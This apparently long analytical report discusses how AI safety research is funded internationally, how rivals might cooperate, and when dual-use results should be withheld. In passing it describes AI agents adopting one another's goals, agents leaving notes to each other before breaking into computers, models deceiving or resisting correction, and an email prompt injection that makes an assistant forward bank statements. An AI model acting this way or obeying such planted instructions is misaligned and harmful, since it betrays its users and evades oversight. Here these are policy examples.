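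The pledge is nominally larger than the Alignment Project, but the two figures are not directly comparable because compute cannot be used to pay salaries. The mathematician would have little use for $50 million of computing time, while a team that runs thousands of agents together to see whether they start cooperating against their instructions could use a great deal. Nvidia also makes the chips, so the gift probably costs it less than the same sum in cash would.

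Developers similarly give their own products. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and the Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduces the government's description, the lab will be an independent non-profit that begins with detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines and treatments. Most of this research uses AI to protect people and does not make AI itself safer. It could still count as societal resilience, the fourth area of the Singapore Consensus, because a chatbot might have helped someone make the pathogen involved. A government that included the whole £300 million in its spending on AI safety research would be using a very broad definition of the field.

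### Funds that companies run or back together

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has an AI Safety Fund for researchers outside those companies. The fund began with just over $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and others backed a $10 million call for research on multi-agent safety, meaning the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. One reason to fund this research is that a developer that tests one agent at a time would miss behaviour like that in the Hugging Face incident, in which agents adopted one another's goals.

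The terms of the main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who is eligible | What recipients must publish | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, grants | A review panel and a selection board; each funder may also score bids | Universities and non-profits anywhere | No general duty; restrictions vary by funder and project | The recipient, with a free licence for the fund |
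| Alignment Project, investments | The same process, with extra terms from investors | Companies anywhere | No general duty; commercial secrecy may apply | The company, in which the investor holds a share |
| LawZero | Two governments chose the institute | LawZero only | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nvidia's compute | Not reported | British laboratories, several already named | Not reported | Not reported |

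Governments and companies rarely put contract terms in a press announcement, so the missing terms are not evidence of secrecy. But without them, it is hard to tell whether these larger sums will produce knowledge that everyone can use. A taxpayer in Berlin might reasonably expect LawZero to publish its methods in return for German money, and could more easily find out whether it will if the governments released the agreement.

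### Should developers pay for research on their own products?

OpenAI and Anthropic help to pay researchers whose findings could embarrass them, delay a release or support a new law. The worry is that they will get less critical research in return. A company can achieve this without suppressing a paper, by funding questions it would like answered, such as how to make a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, and not funding others, such as whether anyone should build a more powerful model at all. Researchers who hope for a second grant may learn which questions the company welcomes. The company also gets useful outside research at a modest price and some credit for caring about safety.

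There is still a good case for taking the companies' money. They profit from their products and create much of the risk, so it seems fair that they should help pay to reduce it. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, the Alignment Project would have been about a fifth smaller and, at its average grant size, might have supported a dozen fewer teams. Outside researchers are also likely to be more independent than a company's own staff. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made a similar argument when the company joined the fund, saying that no organisation could solve the hardest problems in isolation and that the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

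Who pays for research matters more in some cases than in others. Anyone with the right training can check the mathematician's proof line by line, and it is no less valid if OpenAI paid for it. But researchers studying how often OpenAI's latest model deceives its users have to choose which situations to test, decide what counts as deception, and perhaps rely on the company for access to the model. A small bias in each choice could change the answer without anyone being dishonest.

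The Alignment Project has several safeguards. A government institute runs it, the criteria are public, and recipients own their results and must declare money from other sources. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment onwards. OpenAI is very unlikely to have shaped the original call, since Anthropic and Amazon were among the backers named at the launch but OpenAI was not.

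These safeguards leave some gaps. The rule that keeps research sponsors off the final panel prevents the institute's advisers from favouring their teams, but it does not limit a company's influence. Each funder may apply its own criteria, and the published guidance does not explain what happens if the panel likes a proposal and a company does not. A company that could choose which projects its money supported would in effect have a veto over part of the fund, though other backers could still pay for the rejected work. Because restrictions on publication vary with the source of the money, a grantee's freedom to report unfavourable results may also depend on who funds the work.

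Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field, even when no companies are involved. Bengio sits on the advisory board that guides the Alignment Project's research focus, and his organisation, LawZero, received one of the project's grants. There is no evidence that he influenced the award, and a fund for this subject would be worse if it could not consult Bengio or support LawZero. The usual remedy is for advisers to withdraw from decisions about their own organisations and for the fund to publish a record of these withdrawals.

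Most of the gaps would be simple to close. The companies could pay into a common pool without having a say over individual projects, and every agreement could guarantee the right to publish, with a short delay if a result would help attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little by agreeing if they want the independent research that Glaese described. The problem with gifts of credits is harder to fix. A laboratory that has built its experiments around a company's models cannot easily take its credits elsewhere, and it may hesitate to publish something the company would dislike.

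### Missing countries and topics

The 800 applications to the Alignment Project came from 42 countries, but according to the UK government the 60 successful projects came from eight. Applicants from at least 34 countries therefore won nothing, which could have happened even with fair reviewing. At a success rate of 7.5%, a country with five applications of average quality would have about a two-in-three chance of getting no award (0.925⁵ ≈ 0.68), and many of the 34 may have had fewer than five.

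But some of the rules favour rich institutions. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, so the host has to cover salaries first and then claim the money back. A large American university could do this easily, but a small research group in Nairobi might be unable to pay its staff for the first month. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. The first call was also open for only six weeks, which suits people who already work on alignment and have a proposal half written. The institute wanted newcomers, who would probably have needed longer.

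The list of governments that pay is even shorter. Of the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes, only Britain, Canada and Australia contribute to the Alignment Project. The United States, Japan and the European Union do not, though Germany now supports LawZero. No Chinese government body or company is among the backers, although the Singapore Consensus had many Chinese contributors. Each government has some reason to let the others pay, because a published safety method is a public good. One country can use it without using it up, and cannot easily keep others from using it.

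The choice of topics follows the funders' interests. The Alignment Project pays for work on misaligned systems, Nvidia's pledge focuses on agents and robots, and the biosecurity laboratory will work on disease. None of them is an obvious source of money for the audit of hiring software, even though that software is rejecting applicants now. Some national programmes do cover bias, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge that Kyle mentioned, but researchers who study social harms have no comparable cross-border fund. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would attribute this gap to the Catastrophic Conception. A simpler cause may also be that governments find it easier to pool money against dangers that cross borders, such as an escaped AI agent or a new pathogen, than to pay for an audit of another country's employers.

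## What larger international arrangements are proposed, and would states join them?

Governments may together spend too little on published safety methods because these are a public good. Several proposals try to solve this. The least ambitious would enlarge grant funds like the Alignment Project, and the most ambitious would let only one international body build the most powerful AI.

### Why each state would rather let others pay

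Suppose that states A, B and C could each fund a safety project for $10 million. Every project publishes its results, which save each of the three states $6 million in avoided harm. The net gains, in millions of dollars, depend on how many states pay:

| States that pay | Gain to each state that pays | Gain to each state that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 18 − 10 = 8 | – |
| Two | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 |
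| One | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 |
| None | – | 0 |

Each state always gains $4 million more by refusing to pay than by paying. If the other two pay, for example, it gains $12 million by refusing and only $8 million by paying. If all three governments reason like this, none of them pays and they all gain nothing, although each could have gained $8 million.

If a project costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* states, the group should fund it when *nb* is greater than *c*. A state that considers only its own benefit will fund it when *b* is greater than *c*. Many projects meet only the first condition.

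Some states would pay anyway. If each project saved A $12 million, perhaps because its companies use more AI, A would gain $2 million even if it paid for a project alone. B and C could then use A's results without funding anything, so the world would get one project instead of three. Something like this may have happened with the Alignment Project, which Britain started and only two other governments have joined.

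An agreement can change the calculation if each state promises to pay only if both of the others do. A refusal then leaves everyone with 0 instead of 8, so all three should sign. But C may refuse, hoping that A and B will go ahead without it, since they would still gain 2 each and C would gain 12. To prevent this, A and B have to be willing to give up their gains of 2, and C has to believe that they would.

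The example assumes that everyone can use the results, but a government can keep a method secret or share it only with allies. Restricting access does less good for the world, though it gives the government more reason to pay, because it can trade the method for something else.

Only frontier developers can use some safety research results, and most countries have no such developers. For example, a new method for training large models not to deceive their overseers would help a hospital in Nairobi only if the company that made the hospital's model adopted it. Kenya would therefore have more reason to fund methods for checking imported models than methods for training them, unless it could also make foreign companies use the training methods.

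The model also fails if research helps a rival. Suppose A and B are military rivals, and a method for making AI follow instructions would also improve B's weapons. If A counts this as a loss of $7 million, the method is worth $6 million − $7 million = −$1 million to A. A would then want nobody to publish it, even if C had paid for all of the research. A bigger fund cannot solve this, so it matters which topics rivals can safely share.

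### What could rivals share?

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

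Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways cooperation on AI safety could harm a participating state. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It might help a rival catch up. It might reveal secrets that have little to do with AI, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks, which researchers would need to know to estimate what an AI cyberattack could do. Or a hostile partner might use the project to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

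They then assess verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations against these four risks, and judge that rivals can work together more easily on the first two.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Verification is relatively safe because confirming a claim does not usually improve the system. The two sides can also agree beforehand on what inspectors may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors whose resolution the treaty limits. However, an inspector counting chips in a data centre might also notice how its security works, and a partner who helps design a verification tool might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

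Protocols are written procedures, such as rules on which AI incidents a company must report and to whom. They mostly set down what all sides already know, so they reveal little. The main danger is that a government will push for standards that suit its own companies.

Infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for other things, such as training a weapons system on the same chips that run safety experiments. Evaluations are riskier partly because testers try to get a model to perform as well as possible, and the techniques they use can help developers. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that instruction built in. A test of dangerous abilities also gives anyone who wants those abilities a score to aim for.

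The risk varies a good deal within each area. Tests for false or biased content, for example, need not reveal anything sensitive. Of the four teams in the earlier example, the auditors of hiring software could probably share their work with a rival most easily, and the biologists least easily. But governments are more interested in cooperating against biological weapons than against biased software. The US–China dialogue raises a similar problem, because the American treasury secretary expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and such methods fall into one of the two riskier areas.

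The researchers rated these risks by judgement rather than measurement, and deliberately left the benefits for later work. A topic can be safe to share because it has little value. The four areas also omit much safety research, including interpretability and most of the theory that the Alignment Project funds. The proof about reward learning would probably be rated low on all four risks, since it requires no secrets, shared machines or access to anyone's model.

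Individual researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American researchers have co-authored AI safety papers with Chinese researchers more often than with those of any other foreign country since 2017. However, most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus cites this study for the idea that research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", in which competitors can cooperate at "little to no competitive cost". Bengio and colleagues make an exception there for sensitive intellectual property, but the claim is still more optimistic than the study supports, since the study found two areas relatively safe for cooperation and two less so.

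Civil aviation is an example of an area of mutual interest. Rival airlines and aircraft makers learn from one another's crashes, and countries that distrust each other still exchange findings about them. A crash frightens every airline's passengers, and finding out why a competitor's rudder jammed does not teach a manufacturer how to build a faster plane.

The comparison works well for AI incidents. If one company finds that its agents leave notes for one another before breaking into other people's computers, its competitors can watch for the same behaviour, and the warning is unlikely to help them much in building a better model. The comparison works less well for safety methods, which can also make a product more attractive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots both safer and much more popular, whereas most rudder repairs only improve safety.

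Aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft until its maker fixes a fault, so a shared finding leads to a repair, whereas AI developers can usually ignore such findings. Countries share reports on airliners but not the designs of their fighter jets. Governments cannot easily classify a frontier model as civilian, because the same model can book a holiday and search a foreign ministry's network for weaknesses.

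### Five designs

International arrangements for safety research could take at least five forms. They differ in how much control members have to give up:

| Design | Members | Money | Who controls the results | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled grant fund | Any willing government or donor | One pot, paid out as grants | Researchers, within the terms of their grants | Too few states contribute |
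| Matched national budgets | Governments that trust one another's figures | Each spends its own at home | Each government | States relabel research they already fund |
| Network of institutes | Governments that have an institute | Each pays for its own | Each institute, and the companies it tests | A government cuts off access to models |
| Joint safety laboratory | States that sign a treaty | A common budget | The laboratory's governing council | High costs, delays and leaks |
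| Single multinational developer | Every state that could host a competitor | Members' contributions | The developer and its members | One important state stays out |

A pooled fund is the easiest to start, because it needs no treaty and one government can run it for the others. It can also support many approaches at once. A larger version could use the conditional promise from the three-state example. Britain might offer £50 million if five other governments together contributed the same amount. A government considering free-riding would then know that by refusing, it might lose the whole fund.

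Under matched national budgets, each government promises to spend more on safety research at home if the others do. No money has to cross a border, so this is easier to defend to voters than paying foreign laboratories. But a government could appear to keep its promise by relabelling research it already funds, just as a company could to meet a fixed minimum share, so someone would have to check the figures. Different states might also pay for the same experiments.

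A network of AI safety institutes already exists. Ten countries and the European Union backed international cooperation in this field in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and most of them helped to found the network later that year. It lets institutes compare methods while each government keeps its own staff, money and secrets, but any member can withhold whatever it likes.

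*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties and recommends one that would give such a network legal power. Institutes would oversee audits of any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and could order a developer to pause if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would make the network a regulator, but would not necessarily fund any more research.

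A joint laboratory could be modest or very ambitious. Bucknall and colleagues describe the modest kind, a shared cluster of chips for safety experiments that are too large for most universities. The partners could also use the cluster to test verification tools, since they would want to check what everyone was running on it.

The ambitious proposals would create an international body that builds powerful AI and stops others from doing so. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set limits in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve models trained with more than 10²³ operations for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also study alignment, and would ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others also includes a joint laboratory, but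 bases limits on how much risk is tolerable rather than on a number.

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the best-known plan for a single developer. In the version by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, only MAGIC could train models using more than 10²⁴ operations. If every country complied, this would largely solve the problem of spillover to rivals, because only the consortium, in which they all had a share, could make full-scale use of a discovery that made AI more powerful.

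These limits are low by current standards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times MAGIC's limit. Bilge's absolute ban would begin at a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations above which President Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report their training runs. Governments would therefore have to make companies hand over or abandon a business they already have, which is harder than agreeing on a limit before anyone has passed it.

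MAGIC would also have to include every country that could host a competitor, because it would lose its monopoly if one large country stayed out. A grant fund, by contrast, can be useful with only three members. If MAGIC made a serious mistake, no independent laboratory would have a comparable model with which to discover it.

### What carries over from CERN?

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a joint laboratory. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. Each pays according to its national income and has one vote on the governing council. CERN's convention bars it from research for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

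The funding rule, under which members pay in proportion to national income, would also suit an AI safety laboratory. If three states with national incomes of $6 trillion, $3 trillion and $1 trillion set up a laboratory that cost $1 billion a year, they would pay $600 million, $300 million and $100 million respectively. Because a treaty would fix these shares, no member could wait each year to see whether the others would pay, although a state could still refuse to join or later leave.

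CERN's reason for sharing a machine applies only partly to an AI safety laboratory. No single European country wanted to pay for CERN's colliders, and physicists can use a collider for decades. A safety laboratory could also buy chips that no university could afford, but it would have to replace them every few years to keep up. With CERN's budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, it could probably afford to build one leading AI system from scratch but would struggle to match companies that release several models a year.

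Frontier developers hold much of the most important evidence about AI safety because they own the models and the records of how they behave, whereas CERN has no commercial rival with a bigger collider. A joint AI safety laboratory would need the developers' permission to study their latest models. Otherwise it would have to use open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues estimate to be 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Those would be good enough for much research on why models deceive people or resist correction, but studying them might miss faults that appear only in the most capable systems.

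CERN's openness is the hardest part to copy. CERN can publish everything because its results, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, are of little use for causing harm. A safety laboratory could publish a proof or a method for detecting lies, but probably not a working jailbreak or a list of questions about nerve agents. It would need an agreed rule about which results to share with members and which with the public, and members who did not trust one another would argue about each case.

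Despite its scientific purpose, CERN has not kept politics out altogether. It let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the United States, China and Russia are building with other partners, shows that rivals can share an expensive project for a long time. Such projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private start-ups may overtake it. A joint AI project delayed that long could be out of date by the time it was finished, given that ChatGPT did not exist nine years ago.

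### Objections to a joint laboratory

If only a few hundred people in the world can do a certain kind of alignment research, a large new laboratory in Geneva might draw them away from London and Montreal without producing much more research. Gathering them in one place might also lead them to follow one director's ideas. CERN limits this concentration by letting most of its scientists keep their university jobs and visit when they need the machines. A safety laboratory could do the same, and much of its work could be done remotely. Where researchers don't need a shared machine, a grant fund makes more sense.

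A laboratory in a place like California could not count on getting visas for Chinese researchers, and Chinese officials might not let them go. A treaty could put the laboratory in a country acceptable to both sides and give its staff the right to live there. That would not help with restrictions based on nationality rather than place of work. Earlier in 2026, the American government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Under a rule like that, a German researcher at a laboratory in Geneva could be unable to use the model she had come to study.

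Capability spillover is a stronger objection to some laboratories than to others. Bilge's laboratory would build advanced AI as well as study its safety. If the treaty failed to stop companies from building advanced AI too, the laboratory would be one more competitor in the race, with public funding. A laboratory that only examined other people's models would add less to the race, although some of its discoveries would still help developers make better products. Members could require an estimate of the spillover before approving a project.

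Governments may also worry that a shared laboratory will help their enemies. A member could use the chips for weapons research or tamper with the software. But sharing makes some of this easier to notice because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a state trying to gain a decisive advantage on a common system would be doing so where its partners could see. The worry is reasonable for the most sensitive tests, which members could run domestically, but it is a weak reason not to share a cluster for experiments on models that anyone can download.

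The last objection is about who decides what the laboratory studies. If most of the money came from the United States and Britain, it would probably study what worried those two governments. A Kenyan minister could fairly object if it had forty people working on rogue agents and nobody testing whether safeguards work in Swahili. CERN's rule of one vote per country would help, but the biggest contributors might pay less if smaller countries could outvote them. As a compromise, contributors could set the total budget, an equally divided council could choose the topics, and independent reviewers could choose the projects. This would not satisfy anyone completely, but it would be fairer than letting each donor choose the projects it prefers.

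### Oversight and money in 2026

Governments said a lot about international cooperation on AI in the autumn of 2026, but mostly about oversight, such as making companies test their models and report incidents. Research funding is a separate matter, since a government can support international rules without funding research, or the reverse.

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also proposes that UN members explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI reaches certain capability levels.

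The first list of signatories had leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. They included rich countries such as Germany, Canada and Australia, and poorer ones such as Kenya and South Africa. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the usual reason for cooperating, that the risks "cross borders", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

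The statement does not call for anyone to fund safety research. Its closest request is that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Signing it cost nothing, whereas a government in the three-state example had to find $10 million before anyone could tell whether it was serious.

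Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement. This makes anything like MAGIC unworkable for now, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. It matters less for a research fund. Britain runs the Alignment Project although it did not sign. Canada and Australia signed and contribute to the fund, but most of the other signatories have not contributed. Whether a government wants more oversight is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will pay for research.

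Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles and standards, and wanted his country to be an "honest broker" between other nations. Trump called the idea of worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

A smaller group went further in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository that might include benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

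The repository would be a public good and would cost little, because the companies and institutes would already have paid for most of its contents. It might not contain the most useful results, since each contributor could withhold them as sensitive. The signatories also agreed to study a special mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The leaders of Britain and Japan and the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries were not on the list of signatories. The declaration remains open, so those countries could still join.

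### The dispute over early access

Any arrangement that needs access to the newest American models also needs the American government's consent. Britain learned in September 2026 that it needed this consent too, although it had the best-funded institute of its kind and a long history of testing models before their release.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until American officials had reviewed them. CNA carried the report in *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and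 that another reason was that "they're American companies".

Anthropic had already released one important model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to a limited group on 1 September without letting Britain's institute test it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It is unclear whether Anthropic was already following a government request. The institute was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

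The restriction did not last long. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test leading models before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that neither Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies had immediately commented. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

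The American position was fairly reasonable. If a new model can find weaknesses in government computers, it makes sense to repair them before more people, even allies, can use it. A review with a fixed time limit would have allowed for this without leaving the British unsure whether they would ever get access. The episode shows that a close ally can lose access within days and regain it just as informally. A joint laboratory would be in a weaker position than Britain if its members included countries that Washington trusted less.

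The dispute was about testing, so it did not directly affect grants. The Alignment Project's mathematicians could continue their proofs, and researchers using small or open-weight models could continue their experiments. This is a good reason for countries without frontier developers to begin with a larger pooled fund, and perhaps a shared cluster for work on open-weight models. Canada, Germany and Australia could do both without US cooperation. They would learn less about the newest systems, but they would not have to stop work whenever US policy changed.

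A treaty could promise access for a fixed period and require notice before anyone withdrew it. Companies under US jurisdiction would still have to obey American law, so the promise would be worth something only if the United States signed. Trump dislikes global regulation, so the United States is unlikely to sign a treaty on oversight. He might find it easier to accept a narrow project on verification, which would help American officials check what China was doing. Chinese officials would also have reason to want it, because it would help them check what the United States was doing.

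## When should a dual-use result be withheld?

A dual-use result is a finding that can be used both to protect people and to harm them. The biologists' test questions, for example, would help a developer find out what its chatbot knows about pathogens, but might also show a terrorist which facts matter most. Researchers with such a result have to decide separately whether to publish the finding, release the code or data behind it, and release any model they trained, though people often argue about these as if they were one decision.

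In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the trained weights of the larger versions. It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news, so it released the weights in stages over several months. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that each part of a publication helps different people. A new idea matters most to skilled researchers who could not quite have had it themselves. Code matters most to less skilled people, because experts could write it from the paper, and weights matter most to those who cannot afford the training. All three groups can use what is published but could not have produced it themselves.

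A team worried about amateur fraudsters might therefore publish its paper but withhold the code. This would do little against an intelligence agency, which would need only the paper.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. An idea hazard is dangerous even without details, as when learning that a fission bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody will build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially powerful way of doing harm that is already public, because this saves an adversary from having to search for it among many others.

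Holding back code or data does not reduce an idea hazard, and can create an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. The publicity about GPT-2 instead attracted two master's students at Brown University, who rebuilt and published a version of the model to show that withholding the weights would not stop anyone determined.

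Bostrom thinks the benefits of information may be so large that society still invests too little in finding and spreading it, and he does not conclude that people should generally keep dangerous knowledge secret. He also describes a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of reporting the truth.

### Why software security is a poor guide

People who find a software flaw usually warn the company that makes the program, wait for a fix, and then publish. They argue that attackers would probably find the flaw anyway and that defenders need to know about it. AI researchers have borrowed these arguments. Grover's developers published the code for their model, which was designed to write fake news, saying that studying the threat would help people guard against it. Richard Socher of Salesforce at first thought such models were not dangerous and criticised OpenAI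 for delaying the release of GPT-2. When his own team released a model, he said researchers needed access to such models because they were dangerous.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that openness works for software in particular because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Software flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so keeping a flaw secret achieves less.

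Publication helps defenders less in some other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

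Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the lock problem, because it exploits social habits. Criminals have used AI to fake a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it would sometimes flag real callers, and the telephone company might have to monitor calls to use it. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector.

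They tentatively conclude that publication would increase the harm from misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. But they consider only misuse, so a result could fail their test and still be worth publishing for its benefits to science or the economy.

### A test for publication

Much of this reasoning can fit into one inequality. Researchers should publish if

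*D*(1 − *p*) > *A*(1 − *q*).

Here *D* is the harm that defenders could prevent with the result, and *p* is the chance that they would soon learn it anyway. *A* is the extra harm that attackers could do with the result, and *q* is the chance that they would soon learn it anyway.

Suppose one team finds that instructions hidden in an email can make an assistant forward its owner's bank statements. The developer can block the attack within a week. Another team finds a way to clone anybody's voice from three seconds of speech, for which there is no good defence. With invented figures that differ only in what defenders can do, the test gives opposite answers:

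| | Email flaw (patchable) | Voice cloning (unpatchable) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm defenders could prevent, *D* | £20 million | £2 million |
| Chance they would soon know anyway, *p* | 20% | 20% |
| Harm attackers could add, *A* | £10 million | £10 million |
| Chance they would soon know anyway, *q* | 50% | 50% |
| Expected gain to defenders | £16 million | £1.6 million |
| Expected gain to attackers | £5 million | £5 million |
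| Publish? | Yes | No |

Warning the developer a few weeks before publication would further strengthen the case for publishing the email result, since most attackers would learn of the flaw after it was fixed. A warning would barely change the voice case, because banks and families would have no fix to install.

The test can also favour publishing one part of a result and withholding another. If the voice team published only a description of what its method could do, few criminals would be able to build it, and *A* might fall to £1 million. Banks would still learn to stop trusting voices, so *D* might stay at £2 million. The expected gains would then be £1.6 million for defenders and £0.5 million for attackers, so the team should publish the description and withhold the code and weights.

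The answer depends heavily on *q*, which researchers can only guess. The voice team could justify publishing everything if it thought attackers were more than 84% likely to have the method soon anyway, and a team that wants to publish may easily persuade itself of this. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest a useful restriction, which is to ignore the chance that another research group will publish the same thing, because if every group relied on that chance, they would all publish. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

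### Giving defenders a head start

Two mathematical models from 2026 deal with the timing of a release. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 90 days that researchers customarily give a company to fix a software flaw before they publish it. This delay protects users if attackers do not already know about the flaw, the company can patch it before attackers find it, and users can install the patch before attackers turn it into an attack. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold, because it makes flaws easier to find and can turn a patch into an attack within hours. Landolt and colleagues therefore ask whether a laboratory should give a new AI model to defenders before everyone else.

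In their game, each round lasts a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack, or "exploit". The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. Shipping takes one week. Every other step succeeds with a certain probability each week, *κ*, and so takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. The probabilities depend on which AI model each side has. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the study's estimates imply these average times for a single flaw:

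| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The attacker has fewer steps to complete than the defender, so giving everyone a better model speeds up both sides and leaves the attacker ahead. In Landolt and colleagues' full game, moving both sides from the older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly helped defenders. Giving Mythos Preview only to defenders lowered the frequency to 0.26. When there were two flaws to fix, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks. When the researchers varied their estimates, giving defenders some head start was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which two AI models they compared.

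Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release. This is good evidence that defenders can use a head start, though nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

The model's result assumes that attackers have no other way to get the new capability, such as theft or a rival company's model. Its probabilities come from five imaginary security experts simulated by GPT-5.1. If Opus 4.6's weekly probability of building exploits were 18% instead of 14%, which is within the panel's range of disagreement, the defender's lead in the table would disappear. Defenders would still do better than under a public release. The 24-week figure also depends on an assumed cost of delay to the laboratory, so Landolt and colleagues do not treat it as a precise recommendation.

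### Whom does withholding delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) accounts for the possibility that attackers can get a withheld capability elsewhere. A state agency might steal a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital's security team probably could not do any of these, so withholding the model might delay the hospital more than the agency.

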